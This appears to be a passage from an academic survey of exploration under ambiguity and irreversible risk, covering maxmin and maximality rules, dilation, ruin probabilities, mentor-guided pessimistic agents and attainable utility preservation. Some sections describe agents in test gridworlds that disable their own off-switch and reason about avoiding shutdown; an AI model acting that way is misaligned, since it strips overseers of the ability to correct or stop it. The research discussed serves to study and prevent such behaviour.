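The same rules apply to the discovery probability ξ and the value of surprise v\*. In the one-period example where the novel action has an ordinary value of 8, v\* had to exceed 28 if ξ was 0.1 and 208 if ξ was 0.01. An agent that knows only that ξ is between 0.01 and 0.1 will explore under maxmin if v\* is above 208. Under maximality, it may take either action if v\* is between 28 and 208. But if v\* also has a range, a maxmin agent considers only its lowest value. If v\* could be anywhere from −100 to 10,000, the agent takes the familiar action, and would still take it if the upper limit were a billion.

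### Evidence that widens the range

Evidence can widen a range of probabilities as well as narrow it. *Can Free Evidence Be Bad?* (Bradley and Steele 2016) shows this with two urns. Ten black and ten white marbles are divided between urns X and Y, ten to each, but the agent has no idea how many of each color are in either urn. A fair coin toss decides which urn a marble will be drawn from. The agent can bet that the marble will be black, winning 3 if it is and losing 1 if it isn't.

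However the marbles are divided, the shares of black in the two urns average one half. Every distribution in the credal set therefore gives black a probability of exactly 0.5, and the bet is worth 1. Now suppose someone offers to reveal which urn the coin picked. The probability of black would then be the share of black marbles in that urn, which could be anything from 0 to 1 for either urn. Either answer will therefore widen the agent's probability for black from 0.5 to the whole range from 0 to 1, and the value of the bet from 1 to anything between −1 and 3. Statisticians call this dilation.

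A maxmin agent would decline the bet after either answer, because the worst case is −1. It can foresee this, so it values hearing the answer at 0 and not hearing it at 1. It would therefore pay any amount up to 1 to avoid hearing the answer. Peter Grünwald and Joseph Halpern described cases of this kind in 2004, as did Joseph Kadane, Mark Schervish and Teddy Seidenfeld in 2008.

Good's theorem holds for each distribution in the set taken alone. Bradley and Steele explain the conflict by comparing the credal set to a committee. Mrs Black is certain that all the black marbles are in X, and Mr White is certain that they are all in Y. Either would want the answer if they could make the later choice alone, since betting only on the right urn is worth 1.5 and betting blindly is worth 1. But the committee will make the later choice, and under maxmin its most pessimistic member will always prevent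 the bet. Each member can predict this, so each prefers that nobody asks.

Unlike Neth's Ann, who commits the gambler's fallacy, the agent here updates correctly. Its problem is that it can't commit its later self to a plan. The plan to hear the answer and bet regardless is worth 1 under every distribution, so an agent sure to follow it would lose nothing by listening.

### May an agent refuse free evidence?

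Bradley and Steele present the problem as three claims that can't all be true: paying to avoid free evidence is irrational, having imprecise beliefs is not irrational, and every plausible decision rule for imprecise beliefs sometimes allows an agent to pay to avoid free evidence. They keep the last two claims and weaken the first, so that a rational agent may sometimes avoid free evidence but is never required to. Maximality meets this weaker standard, but maxmin doesn't, because it sometimes requires an agent to avoid free evidence.

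In the urn example, an agent that follows maximality may either bet or decline after hearing the answer, so it can't predict which it will do. Mrs Black values betting at 3 if the urn is X and −1 if it is Y, and declining at 0. Hearing the answer could therefore be worth −0.5, 0, 1 or 1.5 to her, depending on the later choices. Paying not to hear it is worth 1 minus the price. Bradley and Steele count one option as better for a member only if its lowest value is above the other's highest. If the price is small, neither option meets this condition, so the agent may choose either.

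Their general proof applies Good's theorem to each member of the committee. Maximality always permits the later choices that a member would make alone, so the value of those choices is among the possible values of hearing the evidence. By Good's theorem, that value is at least as high as the value of not hearing the evidence. Not hearing it can therefore never be better for any member, and the rule can never require the agent to refuse it.

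However, the rule lets the agent pay a lot to refuse information, up to any price below 1.5 in the urn example. An agent that paid 1.4 to avoid the answer would expect to lose 0.4 overall, when it could have listened, declined the bet and lost nothing. The rule allows this only because the agent treats its later choice as unpredictable. If it could settle in advance how it would choose between permitted options, it would have no reason to pay so much.

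Bradley and Steele argue that no rule can do better. A rule that ranks all options from best to worst, as maxmin does, must violate the independence axiom to accommodate imprecise beliefs. This axiom requires that a preference between two lotteries stay the same when each is mixed with the same third lottery. Agents that reverse such a preference will pay to avoid information in some decision problem. Maximality satisfies independence but does not rank all options. Someone who finds it absurd ever to pay to avoid information could instead conclude that rational beliefs must be precise, which Bradley and Steele consider a last resort.

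Exploration is especially likely to produce dilation when a finding raises a question that the agent can't yet answer. In the urn example, the agent learns which urn matters before it knows anything about that urn's contents. A maxmin agent may refuse such a finding if its plan doesn't include later experiments that could answer the question, even if those experiments are available.

### What ambiguity does to waiting

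Economists have applied maxmin to irreversible investments that an agent can postpone. Nishimura and Ozaki (2002), in *Irreversible Investment and Knightian Uncertainty*, find that more ambiguity makes a firm more likely to wait. Miao and Wang (2004), in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Option Exercise*, find that it makes an agent act sooner. Both papers find that more ambiguity lowers the value of the option to invest.

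Nishimura and Ozaki consider a firm that has a patent and can build a factory to use it, either now or next period. Suppose the factory costs 10. If the firm builds now, it earns 4 this period, then 16 next period in a boom or 4 in a slump. If it waits, it builds only in a boom. The table leaves out interest.

| | Value of building now | Value of waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Boom has probability 0.5 | 4 | 3 |
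| More risk: later profits are 19 or 1 | 4 | 4.5 |
| More ambiguity: boom has probability 0.3 to 0.7, worst case | 1.6 | 1.8 |

Added risk and added ambiguity both lead the firm to wait, but risk raises the value of the patent from 4 to 4.5, while ambiguity lowers it to 1.8. Greater risk makes the boom better, and a firm that waits can still avoid the slump. Ambiguity makes a maxmin firm act as if the boom were less likely. This lowers the value of both waiting and building now, but it lowers the value of building now more, because a firm that has already built can't avoid the slump.

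In Miao and Wang's example, a project worth 100 today costs 145. Its value rises or falls by half in each of two later periods, and the investor values money one period ahead at a fifth of money now. If the probability of a rise is 0.5, the investor should wait for two rises, which would make the project worth 225, and the option is worth 0.8 today. If the probability could be either 0.5 or 0.25, a maxmin investor uses 0.25, invests after a single rise, when the project is worth 150, and values the option at 0.25 today.

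The results differ because ambiguity makes a maxmin agent less willing to choose the option more exposed to it, and that option differs between the two models. Miao and Wang's investor receives a known value when it invests, so only waiting is ambiguous. Nishimura and Ozaki's firm faces ambiguous profits after it builds, and waiting lets it avoid the worst of them.

Maxmin can therefore lead an agent to cause irreversible harm rather than wait. For the site owner in the earlier example, developing now was worth 15 and waiting was worth 19 when preservation had a 0.3 chance of proving valuable. If that chance could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.5, waiting is worth between 13 and 25. An owner who uses maxmin compares the lowest value of waiting, 13, with the 15 from developing, and so destroys the site at once.

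Basili and Fontini (2005), in *Quasi-option value under ambiguity*, reach a third result, that ambiguity raises quasi-option value, the value of learning before an irreversible choice. Their agent is an optimist who uses the best case, and would value waiting at 25 in the site example. Their own example is a right to develop an offshore oil field within 20 years. Development would cost $1,600 million for oil with a present value of $1,516 million, but the right still has value because the price may rise. They value the right once with sellers' asking prices and once with buyers' bid prices, and take the higher figure, $38.9 million rather than $38.5 million. (Their printed formula and inputs give about $90.0 million and $88.9 million.) The two values differ by about 1 percent in both pairs of figures, so the choice between optimism and pessimism matters little here, although it decides what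 happens to the wild site.

### Experimenting when every option has a range

When an agent can repeat its choice, the result depends on whether it applies maxmin to single actions or to whole plans. Suppose the novel action pays either 20 every time or 0 every time, and the chance that it pays 20 is between 0.2 and 0.6. Judged one period at a time, its worst-case expected payoff is 4, so the agent never tries it. But the agent could instead plan to try it once and keep it only if it pays 20. In the worst case, this plan loses an average of 6 in the first period, relative to the familiar action, and gains an average of 2 in every later one, so it is worthwhile if the discount factor δ is above 3/4. A maxmin planner can therefore explore, but it has to be more patient than an agent that knows the chance is 0.4, which explores if δ is above 1/3.

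If the range for the chance of success begins at 0, the plan loses 10 in the worst case and gains nothing later, so no amount of patience is enough to justify it. This is a serious problem for exploring in the hope of something unforeseen, because an agent that can't describe a benefit may be unable to rule out a zero chance of it. Under maximality, the same agent is always permitted to try the novel action, because trying it is better at the top of the range.

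The distributions in the agent's credal set also need to be uncertain about what the urns contain, so that evidence can bring their probabilities closer together. Suppose instead that each distribution for the two urns is certain about how many black marbles X contains, and the agent draws repeatedly from X, returning each marble. Drawing one black and one white marble rules out the distributions in which all ten marbles are the same colour. No later draw can rule out or change any of the remaining distributions, so the range for the probability of black stays at 0.1 to 0.9 even if 700 of the next 1,000 marbles are black.

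### A simulation of agents that can't compare their options

*The Learning Trap* tested these rules in a bandit problem. Someone using the name dan.pandori posted the essay in July 2026 on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people trying to do the most good they can. Claude Fable 5, an AI model made by Anthropic, wrote all of it, including the argument and the code. The poster chose the line of argument from several that the model proposed, and says that he read the essay and the code and reproduced the results.

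The essay is a reply to Anthony DiGiovanni, who argues in *Cluelessness* (2025) that unawareness leaves people with too coarse an understanding of their actions' possible consequences to compare any two actions by their total effects. He concludes that nobody is justified in preferring one action to another on impartial altruistic grounds.

In the simulation, each agent chooses 500 times between a safe option worth 0 and ten options with unknown values, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each time it chooses an uncertain option, it gets a noisy reading of that option's value. The agents with credal sets start with many normal distributions for each option, with means from −1.5 to 1.5 and a standard deviation of 1. The scores are averages over 300 runs.

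| Agent | How it chooses at each step | Average total |
|---|---|---|
| Precise Bayesian | Thompson sampling with a single prior | About 661 |
| Free-picker | At random among options that no other option dominates | About 670 |
| Defaulter | Takes an uncertain option only if its worst-case expected value is above 0 | 0 |
| Random | Any of the ten uncertain options | Near 0 |

The gap between 661 and 670 is within the noise, and the order changes with the random seed. The defaulter never took an uncertain option in any run. This is predictable without a simulation, because every option starts with a worst case of −1.5, so the agent never gathers evidence that could change it. The tribe that never skipped its ritual also gathered no evidence, in its case because it was certain of something false.

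The free-picker never reduces its beliefs to a single probability, but it still acts, and its ranges shrink. At the simulation's noise level, n readings of an option reduce its range from 3 to 12/(n + 4), which is 0.5 after 20 readings. The number of undominated options falls from eleven to fewer than two by step 100. This success depends on distributions that update with new readings and on harms small enough that random picks do little damage.

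The essay attributes the defaulter's result to its preference for the status quo. But the defaulter also ignores what it could learn, because it judges each step separately. Suppose it instead planned to try one option twice, continue with eight more trials only if the results were promising, and then keep the option only if even its most pessimistic distribution gave a positive value. Over 500 steps, this plan has an expected total of a little over 1 under the most pessimistic distribution, and more under the others. A maxmin agent that judged whole plans would therefore explore in the simulated world, so pessimism about the options isn't enough to produce the trap.

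DiGiovanni objects to the comparison for another reason. In his comments on *The Learning Trap*, he says he claimed that impartial altruism gives no reason to favour any intervention over any alternative, including inaction, and never that people should default to inaction. *The Learning Trap* had argued that without such a default his conclusion would have almost no practical effect, since people could go on picking ambitious projects. He answers that other kinds of reasons could then decide what people choose. He is right on this point, and dan.pandori conceded that the original argument doesn't strongly favour inaction. The defaulter's score of 0 counts against a rule that some cautious agents might use, but not against DiGiovanni's position.

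The essay makes its own concession with a second simulation, in which an agent chooses once between two actions with equal and opposite values, has no evidence about which is better, and never sees the result. Acting on a precise guess and tossing a coin each earned an average of 0.001 over 200,000 draws. The difference from 0 is noise, since the expected value is 0 when the choice is unrelated to which action is better.

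### Comparing policies instead of single acts

The essay's main argument concerns an agent that can enter an unfamiliar domain once and then decide whether to stay. The familiar domain pays 1 per step for T steps. With probability p, the unfamiliar domain is favourable and pays g per step. Otherwise the agent suffers a single harm of c, loses that step's payoff, and returns home for the remaining T − 1 steps. Entering once has an expected total of

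p · gT + (1 − p) · (T − 1 − c)

and staying home is worth T. Entering is better if p · (g − 1)T is greater than (1 − p) · (1 + c), which rearranges to

p > (1 + c) / ((g − 1)T + 1 + c)

With g = 2 and c = 50, the threshold is 51/151, or about 0.34, if T is 100, and 51/551, or about 0.09, if T is 500. An agent that knows only that p is between 0.15 and 0.9 should therefore enter if it has 500 steps, under both maxmin and maximality, because entering is better under every distribution in its credal set. So an agent can have a determinate reason to find out whether an unfamiliar domain is good even if it cannot say whether it is. Entering is better under every distribution only if the agent has at least 290 steps. With 250, the threshold is 0.17, so maximality permits either policy and a maxmin agent does not enter.

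DiGiovanni grants for the sake of argument that exploring wins for some horizon T, but objects that nobody knows what T is. If beliefs about T are imprecise enough, the agent can't tell whether the eventual benefits outweigh the harm it may do while learning. The formula makes this objection more exact. Because the gain from entering grows in proportion to T, an agent that is unsure of T can use its expected value without knowing the upper end of the range, as long as T is unrelated to whether the domain is favourable. At p = 0.15, the case for entering requires every distribution in the agent's set to put the expected horizon above 289 steps. A long-lived institution might meet this condition for some projects. But the required horizon grows with the harm. If c could be 500 instead of 50, the required horizon would be about 2,840 steps, and if the harm ended the agent's existence, no steps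 would remain in which to benefit.

DiGiovanni's other reply is harder to answer. He points out that becoming aware of some new considerations is much easier than becoming aware of all those that could change whether an action is good or bad overall. In the model, however, one visit reveals everything that matters about the domain. Suppose that entering also has consequences that no visit reveals, with an expected value of h. At p = 0.15 and T = 500, entering is better than staying home by 75 − 43.35, or about 32, before counting these consequences. The comparison is then determinate only if h is above −32 under every distribution. If an agent can't rule out hidden harms larger than that, observing the domain for longer won't settle the question, because by assumption no visit reveals those harms.

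The essay acknowledges that its model reduces growing awareness to the discovery of a single fact with two possible values. It also raises the objection that engagement may never reveal the considerations that matter most, and replies that past engagement has revealed important ones. Much like Grant and Quiggin's inductive argument, this reply gives a reason to expect more discoveries but doesn't put a limit on h. The essay's conclusion is therefore sound where an agent sees most of what it cares about, as a firm does when it enters a new market, and much weaker where the largest effects lie centuries away.

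In his answer to DiGiovanni, dan.pandori calls their remaining disagreement empirical. He thinks that people who learn to predict the short and medium term better will also predict the long term better, and he suspects that DiGiovanni disagrees. DiGiovanni's *AMA* (2026), a question-and-answer thread on the same forum, suggests that they disagree less than that about whether learning is possible. Asked why people are clueless, he says the main reason is that nobody has developed the relevant theory yet, though he is open to the view that no theory could help. If he is right about the main reason, research could eventually put a lower limit on h, but an agent would have to decide whether to fund that research before knowing the limit.

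## Exploration that can cause irreversible loss

In the last model, an agent that entered a bad domain suffered one harm and then returned to its usual payoff. Some trials make that return impossible. An untested drug can kill the patient, and a failed venture can bankrupt the firm. After a loss like that, the agent can't use what it has learned.

### What a small risk of ruin costs

Suppose each trial independently has probability q of destroying the agent. The agent survives n trials with probability (1 − q)ⁿ, which is about 0.37 if q is 0.01 and n is 100. For any q above zero, this probability approaches zero as the number of trials grows.

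To decide on one more trial, let W be the value of the agent's future without it, and let ruin be worth 0. If the agent survives, it has a chance ξ of making a discovery that adds G to the value of its future. If the trial has no other cost, it is worthwhile when

(1 − q)(W + ξG) > W, or equivalently ξG > W · q/(1 − q)

If the familiar action yields a reward of 10 per period and the discount factor δ is 0.99, W is 1,000. At q = 0.01, ξG must exceed about 10.1. If the chance of a discovery is 0.1, the discovery must be worth more than about 101, or an extra 1.01 in every period.

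In the earlier examples, patience favoured exploration because the agent bore the loss from a trial once and benefited for as long as it lived. Ruin takes away the payoff from every later period, so patience raises W and G together. If a discovery would add g to the familiar payoff of 10, the condition becomes ξg > 10q/(1 − q), whatever δ is. An agent that has found an action with a payoff of 20 has more to lose, so it needs twice the expected gain to justify the same risk.

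An agent that repeats the trial until it discovers something has probability q/(q + (1 − q)ξ) of being ruined first. At q = 0.01, this probability is about 9 percent if ξ is 0.1 and 91 percent if ξ is 0.001.

All these figures depend on q, which is a judgement about the unknown. Surviving 100 trials doesn't show that q is close to zero, since an agent with a q of 0.029 would have about a 5 percent chance of surviving them all. At that q, a discovery with a 0.1 chance would have to be worth about 300 instead of 101. The agent's own record can never include a ruin, so it has to estimate q from what happened to similar agents or from its understanding of the action.

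### Agents that have to try everything

Some learning agents are guaranteed to eventually act as well as possible. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, prove that this guarantee is dangerous in a world where the agent can destroy itself.

In this setting, the agent chooses an action at each step and receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. The environment can be any whose probabilities a computer could calculate. The value of a policy is its expected discounted future reward, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every such environment, the value of its policy approaches the best possible value with probability 1. It is weakly asymptotically optimal if, in every such environment, the gap between these two values, averaged over time, approaches 0 with probability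 1. A weakly asymptotically optimal agent can therefore keep exploring in bursts that take up a shrinking share of its time.

Both definitions compare the agent with the best policy from its current position, so an agent that falls into a trap where no action earns anything counts as optimal from then on. Meeting this standard still requires a great deal of exploration, although it seems easy.

Suppose a strongly optimal agent stops trying some plan in a situation that keeps recurring. Another computable environment matches the true one so far, but in it, trying the plan once more would bring the maximum reward forever. The agent can't distinguish the two environments without trying the plan, so it would behave the same way in both and fail to be optimal in the second. To remain strongly optimal, it must keep trying every computable plan, of every length, in every recurring situation. The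 argument assumes that the agent's value in the true environment never approaches 1, since an agent already earning nearly the maximum would have little to gain from the alternative.

The theorem follows from the survival formula. Suppose a recognisable situation keeps recurring, and some plan available in it has at least a probability ε of destroying the agent. The agent will execute that plan again and again, and its chance of surviving n attempts is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which falls to zero as n grows. So with probability 1, either something destroys the agent or such opportunities eventually stop arising. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation, because an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose much of its power to act before it became unable to destroy itself. They compare this to mental hospitals, where staff know that even a pen gives a patient that capacity.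 The result is slightly weaker for weakly optimal agents, because such opportunities may continue, but not at a steady rate.

The theorem covers any event, so the agent will also make every discovery that remains possible for it. But destruction may make most discoveries impossible before the agent gets to them.

The guarantee creates the danger, and an agent can do without it. Cohen and colleagues give an example of a Bayesian agent without the guarantee, with a discount factor of 0.9. One action always gives a reward of 0.5. The other gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on, and the agent assigns a probability of one half to the reward staying at 0 forever. At the start, trying the second action once has a value of 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for ignoring it. But if the agent tries it at step 100 and gets 0, the probability that it will ever give a reward of 1 falls to 1/103. Another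 attempt would then have a value of at most about 0.46, so the agent stops trying and never finds out if the reward changes to 1 at step 200. Cohen and colleagues think it reasonable for an agent to stop when further exploration isn't worth the risk.

The theorem does not specify when the destruction happens, and an agent that could rule out some environments in advance might avoid it. The theorem applies to the known agents with this guarantee, including the agent in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019), which explores more when it expects to learn more. Much of reinforcement learning avoids the problem by assuming that the agent can always return to every state. Zhu and colleagues made this kind of assumption about their spacecraft, so no planet it landed on could be a trap.

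Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee that leaves exploration to a mentor. It hands over control more often when it expects to learn more from the mentor's actions. They prove that its performance eventually at least matches the mentor's and that it hands over control less and less often. In a small simulated world with traps that gave a penalty of 30 at every step forever, the mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Mentee handed over about 7 percent of its steps and earned more reward on average than the mentor or any of three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee can still destroy itself when it acts on its own mistaken beliefs.

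### Pessimism and a mentor

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) addresses the risk of irreversible loss by making the agent pessimistic when it acts alone. The agent ranks its models of the world by probability and keeps the most probable ones until their total probability exceeds a threshold β, such as 95 percent. It then chooses the plan with the best worst-case expected reward among those models, which is the maxmin rule applied to a credal set.

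At each step, the agent also draws one model of the world and one of the mentor at random, according to its current probabilities. If these imply that the mentor would do better than the agent's worst case by more than a random margin, the mentor chooses the action. The mentor also chooses if every plan has a worst-case value of zero. As with Mentee, the agent eventually performs at least as well as the mentor and almost never asks for help.

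The safety result concerns events that have never happened before. For any such event, the true model has a twin that makes the same predictions until the event occurs, then predicts zero reward forever. No evidence before the event can distinguish the two models, so the ratio of their probabilities stays the same until then. If β is high enough, the twin remains among the models the agent considers. Any action that would cause the event then has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent either chooses something else or asks the mentor, even if nobody has described the event or told the agent that it is bad.

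Let w be the starting probability of the true model, and c the twin's starting probability divided by w. The chance that the agent ever causes the event for the first time by its own choice is at most

(1 − β) / (c · w)

If w is 0.01 and c is 0.1, keeping this chance below 5 percent requires a β of 0.99995. Cohen and Hutter suggest that a long initial period under the mentor's control could raise the probability of the true model, which would allow a lower β. But c depends on the event, and is smaller when the agent initially gives that event's twin less probability. A designer who can't describe a disaster therefore can't calculate its c or know how much pessimism would prevent it.

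The result also requires the agent's models to include the true one and its twins. Cohen and Hutter ensure this by including every model a computer can run within certain time and memory limits. This makes the agent impractical to build except for very simple sets of models.

The proof also applies to good events, so sufficient pessimism prevents the agent from being the first to cause a cure. As β approaches 1, so does the probability that the agent never does anything the mentor would never do. A mentor from the tribe would never skip the sunrise ritual, so the agent would keep performing it and lose 1 every day.

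The agent can still improve on the mentor by choosing better among the mentor's actions. In Cohen and Hutter's example, the mentor picks heads or tails by tossing a fair coin, although heads gives a reward of 1 and tails only 0.5. However high β is, the agent eventually picks heads more than half the time. But it depends on the mentor to try new kinds of action, so the mentor has to decide how much exploration is worth. The agent also asks the mentor less and less often, which gives the mentor fewer chances to discover anything for it.

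### Precaution when surprises tend to be bad

In *Bounded Awareness, Heuristics and the Precautionary Principle*, Grant and Quiggin (2012) offer a rule for a decision-maker who has no mentor and doesn't list worst cases. They extend their inductive argument about unawareness by arguing that an agent can also learn from experience that surprises in a certain kind of decision tend to be unpleasant. Ordinary expected utility then favours poorly understood actions because it leaves out some of their possible harms. They treat the precautionary principle as a way to correct this bias. The agent first excludes some strategies, then applies expected utility to the rest.

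If at least one strategy is secure, meaning that it isn't open to bad surprises, the strong form of their principle excludes every strategy that isn't secure. This condition answers an objection by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who argued that strong versions of the principle forbid everything because every course of action carries some risk. But where inaction is also open to bad surprises, as with climate policy, there may be no secure strategy, and the principle then gives no guidance.

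The strong form can also perversely rule out checking for hazards. Suppose a project seems to be worth 10 on everything the decision-maker can list, and a study costing 3 would reveal any serious hazard she hasn't thought of. The strong form excludes the study because she might pay for it and then have to abandon the project, which would leave her 3 worse off than if she had done nothing.

Grant and Quiggin's modified form allows a strategy if it includes a fallback that keeps the loss from a surprise smaller than the gain if there is no surprise. Here, the decision-maker gains 7 if the study finds nothing and loses 3 if it finds a hazard, so she can go ahead with the study. Grant and Quiggin prove that the modified form does better than the strong form whenever the chance of a bad surprise is below 50 percent, and with these figures it does better at any chance below 70 percent.

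In the decision-maker's own model, the study only costs money, so she can't use that model to verify any of this. Grant and Quiggin judge the principle as an observer who knows all the hazards would. For that observer, even the strong form is better than ordinary expected utility if the strategy that looked best would actually lose value. Their later paper, *A preference model for choice subject to surprise*, derives this way of choosing from axioms.

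The value of the modified form depends heavily on whether the study finds the hazard. Suppose there is a 0.1 chance of a hazard that would turn the gain of 10 into a loss of 200. If the study always finds the hazard, the modified form is worth 0.9 × 10 − 3 = 6. If the study misses the hazard half the time, the modified form is worth −4. It breaks even when the study finds the hazard 70 percent of the time.

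Grant and Quiggin also consider who would pay for the study. If the regulator approves projects by default, a developer who gains from a project but doesn't bear its damage has no reason to look for hazards, since a study could only lead to rejection. If the regulator rejects unstudied projects, the developer has a reason to commission a study. They see this as the principle's main role in regulation, because it places the burden of proof on whoever proposes the project.

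### Protecting abilities instead of pricing outcomes

Another approach is to penalise actions that change what the agent could still achieve. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, call this attainable utility preservation. They are concerned about a robot whose designers gave it the wrong goal. If the robot hasn't done anything irreversible by the time the designers correct the goal, it can still achieve the right one.

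The designers choose a set of auxiliary goals, which can be random. For each goal i, Qᵢ(a) is the most the agent could expect to achieve if it took action a now and pursued only that goal afterwards. The agent compares this with doing nothing for one step and maximises

reward − λ · Σᵢ |Qᵢ(a) − Qᵢ(nothing)| / Σᵢ Qᵢ(nothing)

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the owner of the wild site uses three goals: collecting plants, grazing sheep and growing timber. If the owner does nothing, the attainable values are 10, 8 and 6. Clearing the site would change them to 0, 8 and 10. The total change is 14 out of 24, so with λ at 0.67, the penalty is about 0.39.

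The penalty counts increases as well as decreases. Otherwise, the agent could disable its own off-switch without a penalty, since staying on lets it achieve more of almost any goal.

Turner and colleagues tested the method in five small grid worlds, each with a side effect that wasn't part of the reward. They compared it with an ordinary learning agent and with relative reachability, an earlier method that penalises only losses in the states the agent can reach.

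| Side effect to avoid | Ordinary agent | Relative reachability | Attainable utility preservation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a crate into a corner for good | Failed | Passed | Passed |
| Bumping into a person | Failed | Passed | Passed |
| Disabling the off-switch | Failed | Failed | Passed |
| Saving a vase, then putting it back to break | Passed | Failed | Passed |
| Blocking a pallet already on its way to someone | Passed | Passed | Passed |

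Five random goals were enough in the crate world, which suggests that being able to achieve one goal is linked to being able to achieve many others. Turner and colleagues expect that relative reachability would pass all five tests if it also counted increases and compared each action with doing nothing for one step. So the advantage in these tests seems to come from those two choices rather than from using goals instead of states.

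The method has a serious drawback for exploration because it penalizes gains in ability as well as losses, and many useful discoveries increase what an agent can do. An action that the agent expected to double every ability would have a scaled penalty of 1, the same as an action that destroyed every ability. The agent therefore has an incentive not to gain power or improve itself, which *Low impact agency* (2023), a review of such methods, counts as a bonus.

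The method also needs a model that predicts the side effect, although it doesn't need a utility for that effect. The conservationist could add a goal about native plants, but if her model predicted that the moth would eat only cactus, the method wouldn't penalize releasing it. In the tests, the successful agent planned with a perfect model of its world. It used values that another agent had learned over 6,000 practice episodes, taking random actions in the first 4,000. The other agent could push crates into corners and bump into people while it learned.

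Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, list three further limits of the original method. It requires the optimal values for every auxiliary goal, provides no principled way to set λ, and does not guarantee how often violations will occur.

### When a small trial is informative

A common compromise is to explore only in small, reversible or isolated trials. Cohen and colleagues compare this to parents making the world safe for a child to explore: "Breaking an arm is fine; breaking a neck is not." They also list methods that restrict an agent to actions from which it can probably return, or that let it practise in a simulation.

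Splitting an action into smaller trials reduces the total risk only if an early trial produces a warning sign and the agent stops. If a full-scale action has a 1 percent chance of ruin and a trial a tenth of the size has a 0.1 percent chance, running ten such trials carries almost the same total risk as the full action.

Suppose the full action has a 10 percent chance of ruin and otherwise permanently improves the agent's payoff. A harmless trial detects some of the ruinous cases and never gives a false alarm. The table shows what the agent can conclude if the trial finds nothing wrong.

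| Share of ruinous cases the trial exposes | Chance of ruin after a clean trial | Improvement needed to justify the full action |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 11.1% |
| 10% | 9.1% | 10% |
| 50% | 5.3% | 5.6% |
| 90% | 1.1% | 1.1% |

A trial that exposes only 10 percent of the ruinous cases barely changes the decision. Repeating it may help, depending on why it misses the rest. If each repetition has an independent chance of exposing the danger, ten trials together expose 65 percent of the cases. For example, a drug with a rare side effect that harms one patient in 1,000 has a 90 percent chance of harming nobody in a trial of 100 patients, but only a 5 percent chance in a trial of 3,000.

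Repeating a small trial doesn't help if the harm appears only at full scale. The policymaker considering solar radiation management could release a small quantity of particles many times and see no change in rainfall. She still wouldn't know whether the particles don't affect rainfall or each release was too small to have a measurable effect. She could increase the quantity in stages, but this protects her only if the harm grows gradually. If it starts suddenly above some level, she may not detect it until she has caused it.

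A short trial can miss delayed harm in the same way. In Turner and colleagues' off-switch world, the agent shuts down unless it disables the switch within two steps. If it looks only one step ahead, disabling the switch now appears to make little difference to its abilities, because it could still disable it at the next step. For a goal that gives a reward of 1 for every step the agent stays on, the measured change is 1, whereas the change compared with actually shutting down is 250. This is why the version of their agent that looked only one step ahead failed the test.

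An isolated trial contains only what the experimenter puts into it. If the conservationist kept her moths in a greenhouse with some prickly pears, they would eat the cactus and harm nothing else. To learn that they also eat native plants, she would have to put some in the greenhouse, which she had no reason to do. Similarly, a simulation can show unexpected results of the rules its designers gave it, but not the effect of a rule they didn't know. She could learn more by releasing sterile moths outdoors, where they would encounter the native plants but couldn't breed, though she still wouldn't learn what a large population would do.

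## Rules for reserving an exploration budget

An agent that has found a trial it can survive still has to decide how many such trials to run. It can't decide this by calculating the value of information if its model leaves out the main reason to explore. But it often knows more about what it gives up in a trial than about what it might find. In the example where the familiar action has a value of 10 and the novel one has an ordinary value of 8, the agent gives up 2 in ordinary value on each trial. It can decide how much ordinary value it is willing to lose in total and set that amount aside as an exploration budget.

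Setting the amount in advance matters because an agent that decides afresh each time may never choose to explore. The tribe with the sunrise ritual calculates every day that it would lose 9 by skipping the ritual, so it never skips. If it had a rule to skip with a 1% chance each morning, it would discover its mistake after 100 days on average. If the ritual did make the sun rise, the tribe would lose an average of 0.09 a day by following the rule.

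Researchers have proposed several kinds of rule, which differ in what the agent has to know to use them.

| Kind of rule | What the agent must know | What the rule provides | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of time | Which actions it could try | A predictable number of trials | It pays for useless trials, or stops before a rare payoff appears |
| Cap on loss | The value of its usual action and the worst a trial can do | Total reward close to the usual level | A trial does worse than the assumed worst |
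| Price | A probability distribution for each option's payoff | Trials only where the expected gain covers the price | It gives no weight to unlisted payoffs |
| Separate objective | How to measure what it has learned | A reason to explore without any expected reward | It learns things it can't use |

### Shares of time

The simplest rule, called ε-greedy, is to try a random action in a fixed share ε of steps and take the action that looks best in the rest. Suppose an agent tries the novel action in 10 percent of steps. If nothing surprising happens, it loses an average of 0.2 per step, or 20 over 100 steps and 2,000 over 10,000. The loss grows in proportion to the number of steps because the agent keeps exploring at the same rate long after it has learned that the novel action is worse.

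A falling rate avoids this. In *Delightful Exploration*, Osband (2026) sets the rate at step t to M/(M + t), with M = 100 in his experiments. An agent using this rate explores more than the other at first and much less later.

| Steps | Trials at a constant 10 percent | Trials at a rate of 100/(100 + t) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | About 70 |
| 1,000 | 100 | About 240 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | About 460 |
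| 1,000,000 | 100,000 | About 920 |

The total still grows without limit, so the agent never permanently stops exploring. If the rate fell like 1/t², the agent would make only a finite number of trials even if it ran forever, and it could miss a good action forever, as in the searches for which URMAX had no stopping number.

Another option is to explore first and then commit to one action for good. To see how long the first phase should be, suppose that all payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and that the agent knows the familiar action's average. Trying the novel action m times costs at most m. The average of those trials will typically be off by about 1/√m, so if the agent then picks the wrong action, it will usually lose no more than about that much in each later step. Over a horizon of T steps, the total loss is at most roughly

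m + T/√m

which is smallest when m = (T/2)^(2/3). The best number of trials is therefore proportional to T^(2/3), and so is the total loss. With 1,000 steps, the agent should make about 63 trials, or 6.3 percent of the total. With a million steps, it should make about 6,300, which is only 0.63 percent.

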